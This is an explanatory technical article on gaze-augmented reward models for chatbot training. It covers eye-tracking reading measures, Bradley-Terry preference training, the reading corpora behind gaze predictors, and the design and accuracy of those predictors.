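# Predicted eye-tracking features as inputs to language-model reward models

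## Reading measures, reward models and the idea of joining them

Gaze-augmented reward modelling is a technique used in training chatbots. Developers usually tune a chatbot with the help of a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to track how much people would like the answer. Most reward models take only text as input. A gaze-augmented reward model also takes an estimate of how long a person would look at each word, which a small model called the gaze predictor computes from the text. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique under the name GazeReward and reported that it made reward models better at predicting which of two answers people had preferred.

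The technique combines the psychology of reading with alignment, the part of machine learning that aims to make models behave as people want. The two fields share little vocabulary, so this section begins by defining the terms of each.

### What an eye-tracker records

A reader's eyes rest on one spot, usually for a fraction of a second, and then jump to another. The standard terms are "fixation" for the rest and "saccade" for the jump (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*). Readers take in no visual information during a saccade. Most saccades go forward, and one that goes back to an earlier word is called a regression. A scanpath is the whole sequence of fixations and their durations.

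Readers commonly skip words and go back to earlier ones. In *OneStop*, Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 360 native English speakers reading newspaper articles. Among those reading without a question in mind, the average fixation lasted about 192 milliseconds, readers never fixated 36% of the words, and 23% of the saccades leaving a fixated word went backwards.

From the scanpath researchers compute reading measures, which are numbers attached to single words. Five of them recur in the work on reward models. Hollenstein, Chersoni and colleagues (2021), in *CMCL 2021 Shared Task on Eye-Tracking Prediction*, defined them for a contest in which research teams tried to predict the same eye-tracking data:

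- number of fixations (nFix): how many times the eyes landed on the word;
- first fixation duration (FFD): how long the first of those fixations lasted;
- total reading time (TRT): the sum of all fixations on the word, including those on later returns to it;
- go-past time (GPT): the sum of all fixations from the first one on the word until the eyes move to its right, including any on earlier words that the reader went back to in the meantime;
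- fixation proportion (fixProp): the share of readers who fixated the word at all.

Suppose a reader sees the sentence "The senator praised the ambiguous treaty." She fixates "senator" for 210 milliseconds, "praised" for 190 and "ambiguous" for 240. She then goes back to "praised" for 150, returns to "ambiguous" for 180, and finally fixates "treaty" for 230. She skips both articles. The last row of the table requires more than one reader, so suppose three others read the sentence too.

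| | The | senator | praised | the | ambiguous | treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nFix | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| FFD (ms) | 0 | 210 | 190 | 0 | 240 | 230 |
| TRT (ms) | 0 | 210 | 340 | 0 | 420 | 230 |
| GPT (ms) | 0 | 210 | 190 | 0 | 570 | 230 |
| fixProp (four readers) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Go-past time and total reading time differ for two of the words. The second visit to "praised" counts towards its total reading time (190 + 150 = 340) but not towards its go-past time, because the reader had already moved on to the right. Those 150 milliseconds also count towards the go-past time of "ambiguous" (240 + 150 + 180 = 570), although she was looking at "praised". Psychologists generally attribute this kind of time to the effort of fitting a difficult word into the sentence so far.

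Definitions vary a little between datasets. In *EMTeC*, a corpus of eye movements on machine-generated texts, first fixation duration is zero for any word the reader skipped on the first pass, even if she came back to it later. A separate measure covers the later visit. If our reader had skipped "praised" and landed on it only when going back, its first fixation duration would be 0 under the *EMTeC* rule and 150 under the looser rule, which counts the first fixation whenever it occurs.

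Gaze predictors usually learn from data averaged over readers. In the contest data, which come from 30 people reading single English sentences, the average word received 1.1 fixations and 129 milliseconds of total reading time, and 67% of readers fixated it. Averaging removes a lot of noise, but the result describes only how a group tends to read a word, and no longer shows that a particular reader stopped, went back and tried again.

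### What a reward model is

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and its last layer, the output head, turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine which token comes next. A reward model keeps the rest of the network but replaces the output head with one that produces a single number (a scalar) for the prompt and response together. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models go wrong, describes this as replacing a $d_{\text{model}} \times |V|$ matrix with a $d_{\text{model}} \times 1$ matrix, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the length of the vector and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

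The training data are preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that annotators chose and a response $y_l$ that they rejected. Nobody tells the model what number either response deserves. Instead, researchers assume a formula that links the two rewards to the probability that a person prefers the first response. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

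$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the chosen response gets a reward of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model gives the annotators' choice a probability of 69%. Rewards of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. A reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

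Training adjusts the network so as to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. It does this by lowering the pairwise loss, averaged over the dataset:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the example the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the annotators had chosen the other response, the same two rewards would have produced a loss of about 1.17, and training would have adjusted them much more strongly. Two equal rewards give a loss of 0.69, which matches the probability above only by coincidence. *VRM* (2026), which proposes a different kind of reward model, still presents the Bradley-Terry loss as the typical choice.

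Researchers test a reward model on pairs of responses that it did not see in training. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward, and guessing yields 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the margin. If the chosen response gets 1.2, the pair counts as correct whether the other response gets 0.4 or 1.19.

The trained reward model then scores answers in place of human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common alignment method, developers collect preferences, train a reward model on them, and tune the chatbot to produce answers that score well. They also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate answers. In both cases the reward model's mistakes affect the chatbot's answers, so a few points of accuracy are worth pursuing.

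### Why anyone would add gaze

A preference label gives at most one bit of information about two texts that may each run to hundreds of words. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, start from this limit, arguing that the training data show which response a person preferred but not how that person processed the two responses while deciding. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, add that annotators give their verdict after they finish reading, so it may not reflect what went on while they read. An eye-tracker records the reading word by word as it happens.

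The GazeReward paper also raises more practical problems with labels. Careful annotation is expensive and hard to scale, and annotators disagree because they differ in expertise, interpretation and bias. The paper claims that eye-tracking does not suffer from human biases. That claim is too strong, and the paper's impact statement partly retracts it by conceding that gaze predictors inevitably reflect the data used to build them. The later *OASST-ETC* paper, which shares three authors with GazeReward, says only that eye-tracking is more robust against cognitive biases.

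Using measured gaze in a reward model presents three obstacles. Precise eye-trackers cost money, and recordings of people's eyes raise privacy concerns. A reward model also has to score millions of new answers that nobody has read, so no gaze data exists for them. One way around this last obstacle is to use gaze only during training, as an extra target that the model learns to predict alongside its main task. GazeReward instead replaces measured gaze with predicted gaze, which a model can produce for any text at almost no cost.

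Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues liken this step to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model replaces human annotators in labeling preference pairs. In both cases, a model produces data faster and more cheaply than people would. But a gaze predictor outputs reading times rather than judgments about which answer is better, so GazeReward still needs preference labels and uses the predicted gaze only as an input alongside the text.

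### How the idea came about

Researchers in language processing used gaze for years before anyone applied it to chatbots. Lee and colleagues trace one line of this work to 2016, when Mishra and colleagues added gaze features to ordinary linguistic features to detect sentiment and sarcasm. Others used gaze for named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. This work mostly relied on recordings of real readers, which limited its scale.

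Predicting gaze eased that limit. The 2021 contest drew 13 teams. *TorontoCL at CMCL 2021 Shared Task* (Li and Rudzicz, 2021) describes the third-place entry, which later became one of the two gaze predictors in GazeReward. *Synthesizing Human Gaze Feedback for Improved NLP Performance* (Khurana, Singla and colleagues, 2023) moved from single measures to whole scanpaths. Its system, ScanTextGAN, generates a sequence of fixations for a given sentence, and the researchers fed its output to models for sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and similar tasks. They also distinguished explicit feedback, such as rankings, from implicit feedback, such as eye movements, a distinction on which the later work depends.

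*The Pupil Becomes the Master* (Kiegeland and colleagues, 2024) brought eye-tracking data into alignment, using it to tune a language model to write text with a given sentiment. The paper used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues considered that approach too closely tied to one task and one dataset. They put gaze features into the reward model itself, which they say nobody had done before. Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025) have since proposed a gaze-informed version of DPO, arguing that binary feedback misses finer differences in human judgement.

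### The pipeline and the question it raises

Put together, the method runs as follows.

1. Researchers record people's eye movements while they read, and compute reading measures for each word.
2. They train a gaze predictor to output those measures from the text alone.
3. They run the predictor over the prompts and responses of a preference dataset.
4. They give the predicted measures to a reward model together with the text, and train it on the human preference labels with the pairwise loss.
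5. They use the reward model to tune a chatbot or to select among its answers.

GazeReward starts from ready-made predictors, covers the third and fourth steps, and leaves the fifth to future work. Galliamov and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 and, according to Lee and colleagues, made alignment more efficient without reducing performance.

Human preferences enter this chain only in the fourth step, with the labels. The contest data came from people reading sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia, so a predictor trained on such data gets no information about which of two answers someone preferred. It does learn that readers look at some words longer than others, and much of that difference comes from word length and rarity. Li and Rudzicz note from earlier research that readers are more likely to fixate long words and rare words, and this holds whether the answer containing them is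 good or bad.

It is unclear what a reward model gains from predicted eye-tracking features. They may contain some information about how people read an answer that they go on to prefer, or they may only measure how hard the words are. Word difficulty could still help predict preference, since people may well favour answers that read easily, but in that case a count of long and rare words might work as well, without any eye-tracking data.

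## The reading corpora and what their readers were doing

A gaze predictor learns to imitate the readers in its training data, so its output depends on who they were and why they were reading. GazeReward uses two predictors, one trained by Li and Rudzicz on the ZuCo 1, ZuCo 2 and Provo corpora, and the other by Huang and Hollenstein on both ZuCo corpora, GECO and Dundee. None of the readers in these five corpora compared two answers to a question.

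### Five corpora

ZuCo combines eye-tracking with EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The first version, described in *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading* (Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues, 2018), contains recordings from 12 native English speakers. They read one sentence at a time and pressed a button to see the next. In the ordinary reading tasks, 400 sentences came from film reviews and 300 from Wikipedia biographies. Readers rated the film after 47 of the review sentences, based on what they had just read, and answered a question about the content after 68 of the Wikipedia sentences.

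In *ZuCo 2.0*, Hollenstein, Troendle and colleagues (2019) recorded 18 native speakers reading Wikipedia sentences in much the same way, and asked comprehension questions after 12% of the sentences. Both versions also contain a search task, described below. Both recorded eye movements 500 times per second with an EyeLink 1000 Plus, an infrared video tracker.

The other three corpora, GECO, Dundee and Provo, use connected text. In GECO, 14 English monolinguals read the whole of Agatha Christie's novel *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, and Dutch-English bilinguals read half in Dutch and half in English. According to *A Word on Words in Words*, the novel appeared in paragraphs, with up to 145 words on the screen, and readers answered multiple-choice questions after each chapter. *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* reports that ten British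 participants read 20 long articles from *The Independent* for the English part of Dundee, and 84 Americans read Provo's 55 short paragraphs from various sources. *Eye-tracking-while-reading*, a survey of such datasets (Jakobi, Reich and colleagues, 2026), lists an EyeLink 1000 for GECO and a Dr Bouis Oculometer for Dundee, both at 1,000 measurements per second. It lists no tracker for Provo.

The GazeReward paper summarises the corpora in an appendix, and several of its figures differ from those in the corpus papers and later analyses. The table covers only ordinary reading in English.

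| Corpus | Readers | Sentences | Words | GazeReward's figures (readers; sentences; words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZuCo 1, film reviews | 12 | 400 | 7,079 | not listed |
| ZuCo 1, Wikipedia | 12 | 300 | 6,386 | 12; 300; 6,588 |
| ZuCo 2, Wikipedia | 18 | 349 | 6,828 | 18; 349; 6,828 |
| GECO | 14 monolinguals, plus bilinguals for half the text each | 5,300 | 54,364 | 23; 2,449; none given |
| Dundee | 10 | 2,388 | 56,212 | 20; 2,367; 58,598 |
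| Provo | 84 | about 138 | 2,689 | 84; 189; 2,659 |

Dundee's 20 readers include those who read French texts, so the English data come from only ten people. GECO's count of 23 readers may combine the monolinguals with the bilinguals who read a given half in English. Its count of 5,300 sentences comes from *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading*. For Provo, *A study on surprisal and semantic relatedness for eye-tracking data prediction* gives an average of 2.5 sentences per paragraph, or about 138 sentences in all.

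Some of the smaller differences probably come from how researchers split and filter the text. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, the source of the Dundee sentence count above, reports only 51,501 words in the same articles.

The missing film reviews matter for Li and Rudzicz's predictor. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues say that it used 991 ZuCo sentences, 800 for training and 191 for evaluation, but the two Wikipedia sets in their appendix contain only 649.

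### From eye positions to training targets

An eye-tracker produces a list of screen coordinates, each with a time. Software turns this list into fixations, and the fixations into numbers for each word.

In ZuCo 1, eye movements that passed set thresholds for speed, acceleration and distance counted as saccades, and the periods between saccades counted as fixations. Hollenstein and colleagues then drew a box around each word and widened the boxes until neighbours touched, so that a fixation on the space between two words still belonged to one of them. Vertical errors are more serious, because an error of one line assigns the fixation to an unrelated word. To reduce them, the researchers fitted a statistical model with one cluster for each line of text and moved every fixation to its most likely line. They discarded fixations far from the text, as well as fixations shorter than 100 milliseconds,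 which are unlikely to reflect reading.

Other teams process their recordings differently. Jakobi and colleagues point out that setting the minimum fixation at 50 milliseconds rather than 150 changes the reading measures computed from the same recording. A predictor trained on several corpora therefore learns from measures that are not fully comparable.

The next step is to average over readers. Suppose four people read the words "quarterly amortisation schedule" in a chatbot's answer about a loan, with these total reading times in milliseconds:

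| Reader | quarterly | amortisation | schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 210 | 220 | 200 |
| Student | 190 | 680 | 250 |
| Someone skimming | 0 | 240 | 0 |
| Someone checking the sums | 220 | 460 | 190 |
| Average, skips as zero | 155 | 400 | 160 |
| Average, skips left out | 207 | 400 | 213 |

The two averages differ because a skipped word can count either as zero or as missing. If it counts as zero, a low average may mean that people read the word quickly or that many of them skipped it. The 2021 prediction contest data probably count skipped words as zero, since the average total reading time is shorter than a typical fixation.

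In either case the predictor learns that "amortisation" takes 400 milliseconds, although none of the four readers spent that long on it. The accountant's ease and the student's difficulty have both disappeared. Training on the individual times would not bring them back. A text-only predictor sees the same words whoever is reading, so it has to give one number $p$ for all four people. If training minimises the squared error

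$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} (t_i - p)^2,$$

where $t_i$ is the time of reader $i$, the best value of $p$ is again the average, 400. To predict the student's 680 milliseconds, the model would need to know something about the student.

On the same 300 Wikipedia sentences in ZuCo 1, the fastest reader averaged 4.1 seconds per sentence and the slowest averaged 11.7.

Averaging over more readers leaves less noise. If individual times for a word have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, the standard error of the average is about 63 milliseconds for Dundee's ten readers and about 22 milliseconds for Provo's 84. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also average readings of the same text to get a more consistent signal in the OASST-ETC study, which recorded people judging chatbot answers.

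A reward model usually tries to capture what people in general prefer, so an average reader may be a suitable target if the average comes from people doing a relevant task. If annotators linger on a sentence because they doubt it, their average reading time would still reflect some of that doubt. This signal cannot come from averaging over people who read a novel.

Averaging also shrinks the training set, because each word in the text gives only one example per measure, however many people read it. Li and Rudzicz had roughly 15,700 words of ZuCo for training and 2,700 of Provo, or about 18,400 examples. Huang and Hollenstein had around 120,000 words before setting a quarter aside for testing, and nearly 90% of them came from one novel and twenty newspaper articles.

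### How a reader's goal changes the gaze

ZuCo's search task gives direct evidence that people read differently when they have to make a decision. Before each block of sentences, the researchers named a relation, such as the one between a person and an award, and readers had to say whether each sentence contained it. The sentences came from the same Wikipedia collection as those in the ordinary reading task, so the main difference was the reader's goal.

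In ZuCo 1, the average time per sentence fell from 7.2 seconds in ordinary reading to 4.2 in the search task. All 12 readers were faster when searching, and they skipped more words. However, the two tasks took place in separate sessions, which weakens the comparison because readers may have been more practised or more tired in the second.

ZuCo 2 removed this problem by alternating blocks of about 50 sentences between the tasks within a single session. The effect was smaller but still present. The average fell from 5.8 seconds to 4.8, even though the search sentences were slightly longer. Thirteen of the 18 readers sped up and five slowed down.

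The goal also affected where people looked. In example sentences from ZuCo 2, Hollenstein and colleagues show that people kept fixating on words to the end of the sentence during ordinary reading, but in the search task they stopped after the words that answered the question. *The ZuCo benchmark on cross-subject reading task classification* cites similar results from Frey and colleagues, who compared two reading tasks and found that task demands affected eye movements.

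In ZuCo 1, readers skipped short words more often than long ones in all three tasks, even though their goals differed. This suggests that gaze has a fairly stable component that depends on the words and another that depends on what the reader wants to know. A predictor trained on ordinary reading can learn the stable component but not the other, because its input doesn't include a goal and the goal hardly varies in its training data.

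### The distance from a chatbot's answers

An annotator who compares two answers also reads in order to decide. She may stop once an answer is plainly wrong, or go back to a claim that the other answer contradicts. The ZuCo results make such behaviour likely, but they do not show how large the effect would be, because looking for a named relation in one sentence is much simpler than judging whether an answer is helpful.

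In the ordinary reading data, the film rating in ZuCo 1 comes closest to a judgement, but readers rated the film and not the quality of the sentence. So a badly written sentence that praised a film should have received a high rating.

The texts differ as well. ZuCo's sentences average about 20 words, and the longest in the ordinary reading tasks has 62 words. Each sentence appears alone on the screen, so readers cannot go back to an earlier paragraph or notice that the text repeats itself. *The ZuCo benchmark on cross-subject reading task classification* warns that reading isolated sentences affects how people read. About 85% of the words used to train Li and Rudzicz's predictor come from such sentences. GazeReward applies that predictor to a prompt and its answer, which together can exceed the predictor's 512-token limit.

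Lopez-Cardona and colleagues acknowledge in the GazeReward paper that the predictors' training sets are fairly small and not tailored to the task. Their later OASST-ETC paper cites earlier work in which gaze models improved greatly when the training data matched the application. The mismatch would do less harm if predicted gaze served only to estimate word difficulty, because these corpora can supply that estimate.

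### Newer corpora

*EMTeC* narrows the gap in text type by using texts that language models wrote. Its 107 native English speakers each read 42 short texts, including arguments, stories, poems, summaries and news articles. Phi-2, Mistral 7B Instruct and WizardLM 13B generated the texts, using several methods of choosing the next word. Each text fitted on one screen. After reading it, participants answered a comprehension question and rated how difficult and how engaging the text was.

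These texts still differ from the answers that a reward model scores. *EMTeC* excludes models tuned with RLHF, because such tuning might favour some decoding methods over others. The readers did not know that a machine had written the texts, and the researchers dropped any prompt for which a model had referred to itself, repeated the question or replied with a single short sentence. These choices were sensible for a study of reading, but they removed some faults that an annotator would penalise.

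*OneStop* adds scale and a second reading goal. Berzak and colleagues recorded 152 hours of reading covering 2.6 million words, counting a word once for every person who read it. By the same count, ordinary reading by native English speakers in all five older corpora comes to about 1.8 million words. The corpus includes ordinary reading, information seeking, repeated reading of the same text and reading of simplified versions. Researchers could therefore train one predictor on ordinary reading and another on information seeking, and test whether the difference affects a reward model. The corpus draws on only 30 articles, so it adds less variety of text than one might expect from its word count.

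GazeReward's two predictors date from 2021 and 2023, before *EMTeC* and *OneStop* appeared, so they use neither. It is unclear whether anyone has since released a gaze predictor trained on either corpus.

A few smaller datasets come closer to the annotator's task. Jakobi and colleagues list one in which 20 people rated the organisation, coherence and cohesion of 30 texts, and another in which eight people graded 48 essays. In a third, five people judged whether 500 claims were correct given a passage of context. All of these readers evaluated what they read, but only one text at a time. In OASST-ETC, 24 readers chose between two chatbot answers, so both the text and the task match the annotator's, but the dataset is far smaller than the general reading corpora.

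## How a gaze predictor turns text into numbers

Building a gaze predictor is a regression problem. Researchers train a neural network on words whose average reading times they know, adjusting it until its outputs come close to those averages.

GazeReward uses two gaze predictors that were built for other purposes. Li and Rudzicz built one for the 2021 prediction contest. Huang and Hollenstein (2023) built the other for *Long-Range Language Modeling with Selective Cache*, which uses predicted reading time to select the most informative words of a long document for a language model to retain. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept both networks frozen while training their reward models, so the preference labels never influenced the predicted gaze.

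### Five measures from RoBERTa

Li and Rudzicz started from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that computes a vector for each token from the words on both sides of it. On top they placed a single linear layer that converts the vector into five numbers. If $h_t$ is the vector for token $t$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}_t = W h_t + b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix with five rows, one each for nFix, FFD, GPT, TRT and fixProp. Training minimises the squared errors summed over the five measures, and it changes RoBERTa's own weights along with the new layer.

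The reading data are small by the standards of language models, so Li and Rudzicz trained for 100 passes over Provo and then 150 over the ZuCo sentences, compared with the usual advice of two to four. Before combining the corpora, they rescaled each Provo measure to the same mean and standard deviation as in ZuCo, which removed any overall difference in speed between the two groups of readers.

RoBERTa often splits a long word into several tokens, but an eye-tracking corpus has only one set of measures per word. Li and Rudzicz attach the measures to the word's first token. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues follow the same rule when they run the predictor, and set the remaining tokens to zero. In their example, "astrophotography" has three tokens with total reading times of 24.53, 0 and 0. Zero is also the correct value for a word that every reader skipped, so a zero can mean either a skipped word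 or a later token of a split word.

When an input exceeds RoBERTa's 512-token limit, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues split the text into windows of up to 512 tokens that overlap by 50, and combine the two predictions for each overlapping token with linear weights. A prompt and answer of 1,000 tokens would give three windows, covering tokens 1 to 512, 463 to 974 and 925 to 1,000. The prediction for token 513 would depend on only 50 earlier tokens. This probably matters little for the effect of a word's length or rarity, but the predictions cannot reflect that a sentence repeats something from the start of the answer if that start is outside the window.

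### Total reading time from a smaller network

Huang and Hollenstein's predictor outputs only total reading time. It has 17.5 million parameters, against 125 million for the RoBERTa predictor. The embedding layer of T5, another pretrained language model, first assigns each token a fixed vector. A two-layer bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network, then processes the tokens one at a time in each direction, keeping a running memory. Finally, a small network with one hidden layer produces the predicted reading time. Huang and Hollenstein froze the T5 vectors during training so that the predictor would better handle words missing from the reading corpora.

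They also changed the reading times before training. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in more detail in a related paper, *Longer Fixations, More Computation*. They divided each duration by the mean duration in its corpus, averaged over readers, and sorted the results into $K$ groups of nearly equal size. The network learns to predict the group number. Both papers use 12 groups.

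Suppose a corpus has a mean of 200 milliseconds and contains only eight words, and that $K$ is 4:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (ms) | 40 | 60 | 120 | 140 | 200 | 240 | 300 | 500 |
| Divided by the mean | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Level | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Dividing by the mean makes corpora with faster and slower readers comparable. In a corpus with a mean of 300 milliseconds, a word read for 450 milliseconds would get a value of 1.5. The values are then sorted into groups because reading times have a long upper tail, and Huang and colleagues argue that without the groups the network would mostly learn the pattern of the largest values. Grouping also removes differences within the top group. In the table, the words with 300 and 500 milliseconds get the same level, although 60 and 120 milliseconds get different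 ones. A sentence that stops readers for several seconds would therefore get values similar to those of one that only slows them down.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues believe that this treatment partly explains why the predictor worked well in their reward models.

Huang and Hollenstein use a different rule for long words. They give every character the word's level, except the last, which gets a small number. Each token then takes the highest value among its characters. The exception is meant for punctuation. If "treaty." has level 9, the token "treaty" gets 9 and the full stop gets the small number. But when a word's last token is a single letter, that token also gets the small number, and they concede that the method is imperfect.

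The three values for "astrophotography" are 11.23, 11.49 and 10.16, so the whole word is predicted to be slow to read. Two exceed 11, the highest level in training, because the network outputs a continuous number rather than one of the 12 levels.

### How accurate the predictions are

The 2021 contest was part of a workshop on Cognitive Modeling and Computational Linguistics (CMCL). The organisers scaled each of the five measures from 0 to 100. They scored teams by mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and true values, weighting the measures equally.

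Li and Rudzicz also tested some very simple methods. One predicts the median of the training data for every word. Two others use only the word's length, the logarithm of its frequency, whether it contains capital letters, and whether it contains punctuation. The table shows the errors on 200 sentences that they set aside during development.

| Method | nFix | FFD | GPT | TRT | fixProp | Average |
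|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median for every word | 7.208 | 1.162 | 3.547 | 2.732 | 21.179 | 7.165 |
| Four word properties, linear regression | 4.590 | 0.795 | 2.995 | 1.812 | 13.552 | 4.749 |
| Four word properties, support vector regression | 4.440 | 0.723 | 2.728 | 1.728 | 12.077 | 4.339 |
| RoBERTa, trained on Provo and ZuCo | 3.984 | 0.713 | 2.424 | 1.556 | 10.781 | 3.892 |

An error of 1.556 for total reading time is larger than it looks on a scale of 100, because a few very long reading times stretch the scale and most words lie close together near the bottom. Predicting the median for every word, which ignores the text, gives an error of 2.732, and RoBERTa's error is about 43% lower. Fixation proportion is easier to interpret because it is already a percentage. If 67% of readers fixated a word, a typical prediction would be 56% or 78%. This measure accounts for more than half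 of the average error, so it strongly affected the contest ranking.

Using the four word properties, support vector regression, which can fit curved relationships, achieves 86% of the improvement that RoBERTa makes over the median, even though RoBERTa also had the Provo data. The figure is 98% for first fixation duration and 73% for go-past time. The lower figure makes sense because go-past time includes returns to earlier words and should depend more on the rest of the sentence. Li and Rudzicz conclude that surface properties explain much of the variation in all five measures.

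The contest winner, described in Bestgen (2021), *LAST at CMCL 2021 Shared Task*, used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small decision rules, instead of a neural language model. Its inputs were word frequencies, psychological ratings of words, and measures of how strongly neighbouring words go together. Bestgen developed it from an earlier system, also Bestgen's, for predicting word complexity, and it beat every deep-learning entry. If a model of word complexity can be adapted into the best of 13 gaze predictors, averaged reading times in data of this kind must depend largely on word complexity.

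Li and Rudzicz's contest entry had an error of 3.929 on the official test sentences. It averaged the predictions of ten networks that differed only in their random starting points, while the errors in the table come from a single network. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues retrained the model for GazeReward but quote the original errors, so the accuracy of their copy is unknown.

A second contest, in 2022, used four measures. *Team ÚFAL at CMCL 2022 Shared Task* (Bhattacharya, Kumar and Bojar, 2022) used multilingual language models and came fifth, with an average error of 5.72. The two contests had different targets, so this error can't be compared directly with those from the first.

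For their own predictor, Huang and Hollenstein report a mean squared error of 4.02. The unit is squared levels, so the typical error is about two levels out of twelve. They give no simple baseline, but the equal groups make it easy to estimate one. A method that answered 5.5 for every word would have a mean squared error of

$$\frac{12^2 - 1}{12} \approx 11.9,$$

which is the variance of twelve equally common levels. The network removes about two-thirds of that. The comparison is rough, because the levels are no longer equally common once long words have been split into tokens. It also cannot show which of the two predictors is more accurate, since they use different scales, error measures and test texts.

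The earlier predictor of Huang and colleagues, a one-layer LSTM that processes text only from left to right, had a slightly higher mean squared error of 4.40 and a mean absolute error of 1.51 levels. They called this acceptable but not excellent. To check whether its output was useful, they used it in a language model with 12 parallel parts, which updated more parts for words with longer predicted reading times. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, was 75.7 with predicted gaze, 74.7 with levels based on word frequency alone, and 77.3 with random levels. Updating all the parts at every word gave the lowest perplexity, 72.9.

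The gaze predictor did not beat word frequency, which is the control that a test of a gaze-augmented reward model needs. However, the gap between the two was small, and the experiment measured next-word prediction, which is a different task from judging an answer.

### Generating the whole scanpath

Both predictors output averages for each word, which omit the order in which people looked at the words. The reader in the first section went back from "ambiguous" to "praised" and then returned to "ambiguous". Another reader might fixate "praised" twice, then "ambiguous" twice, without going back. If the corresponding fixations last equally long, both readers have the same total reading time, first fixation duration and number of fixations for every word. Only go-past time differs. For "ambiguous", it is 570 milliseconds with the return to "praised" and 420 without. A predictor that outputs only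 total reading time, such as Huang and Hollenstein's, cannot distinguish the two readings.

The difference between rereading and reading slowly could matter for preferences. A person who goes back from a conclusion to an earlier figure may be checking a claim, while someone who spends longer on each word may find the words hard.

Scanpath generators are designed to keep this information. Psychologists wrote the earliest ones by hand as theories of reading. In E-Z Reader, for example, attention moves from one word to the next, and an early check of how familiar a word is triggers the next eye movement. Newer generators learn from recordings. ScanTextGAN trains its generator against a second network that learns to distinguish real scanpaths from artificial ones, and ScanDL (Bolliger and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a scanpath step by step.

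Eyettention generates one fixation at a time. Its original version predicted only which word the eyes would land on. Deng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Eyettention II*, added the landing position within the word and the duration. Each fixation is a triple $f_i = (k_i, l_i, d_i)$, where $k_i$ is the number of the word, $l_i$ the position within it and $d_i$ the duration. For a text $w$, the model first estimates

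$$P(k_i \mid w, f_1, \dots, f_{i-1}),$$

the probability that each word comes next, given the text and all the fixations so far. It draws a word at random from this distribution, then predicts where in the word the eyes land, and finally how long they stay. The new fixation joins the history and the process starts again. A return to an earlier word needs no special treatment, because earlier words have probabilities too.

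To imitate the narrow field of sharp vision, the model gives most weight to words near the current fixation. It multiplies the weight of a word that lies $m$ words away by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Deng and colleagues found that $\sigma = 0.75$ worked best, which makes the factor 1 for the current word, 0.41 for its neighbours and 0.03 for words two places away. The RoBERTa and LSTM predictors have no such limit and use words far to the right that a reader would not yet have reached. This is defensible for total reading time, since people may come back to a word after reading what follows.

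Deng and colleagues report that Eyettention II predicts scanpaths better than earlier models. They also measure how similar two people's scanpaths are when both read the same sentence. This is a useful comparison because people differ so much that no generator should be expected to match one reader exactly.

The approach has two drawbacks for reward models. Each run produces a different scanpath, so a stable score would require averaging over several runs, and adding up the fixations for each word would discard their order. The English training data also consist of single sentences, so Eyettention II cannot learn from them how readers return to a previous paragraph.

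### New texts and new readers

A predictor that is accurate on its own corpus can fail on others, and the published tests of GazeReward's two predictors provide little evidence about whether they do. The 2021 contest's official test used new sentences from the same ZuCo corpora, read by the same people. Huang and Hollenstein held out a random quarter of their data for testing, so their test set shares source texts and readers with the training set.

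Li and Rudzicz's results suggest that extra training data helps slightly. Adding Provo reduced their ensemble's error on the official test from 3.974 to 3.929, or about 1%. The result doesn't test transfer, because the networks trained on ZuCo again afterwards.

RoBERTa-RT, a predictor from October 2026, was better tested. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) trained it on OneStop, GECO and data from MECO, a multilingual corpus, for native English readers of short encyclopedic texts. Together these gave about 79,000 words. They kept six OneStop articles for testing and used all of Provo as an external test, with texts and readers not used in training. They also compared several language models with methods based on 15 word and context features, such as length, frequency and the properties of neighbouring words.

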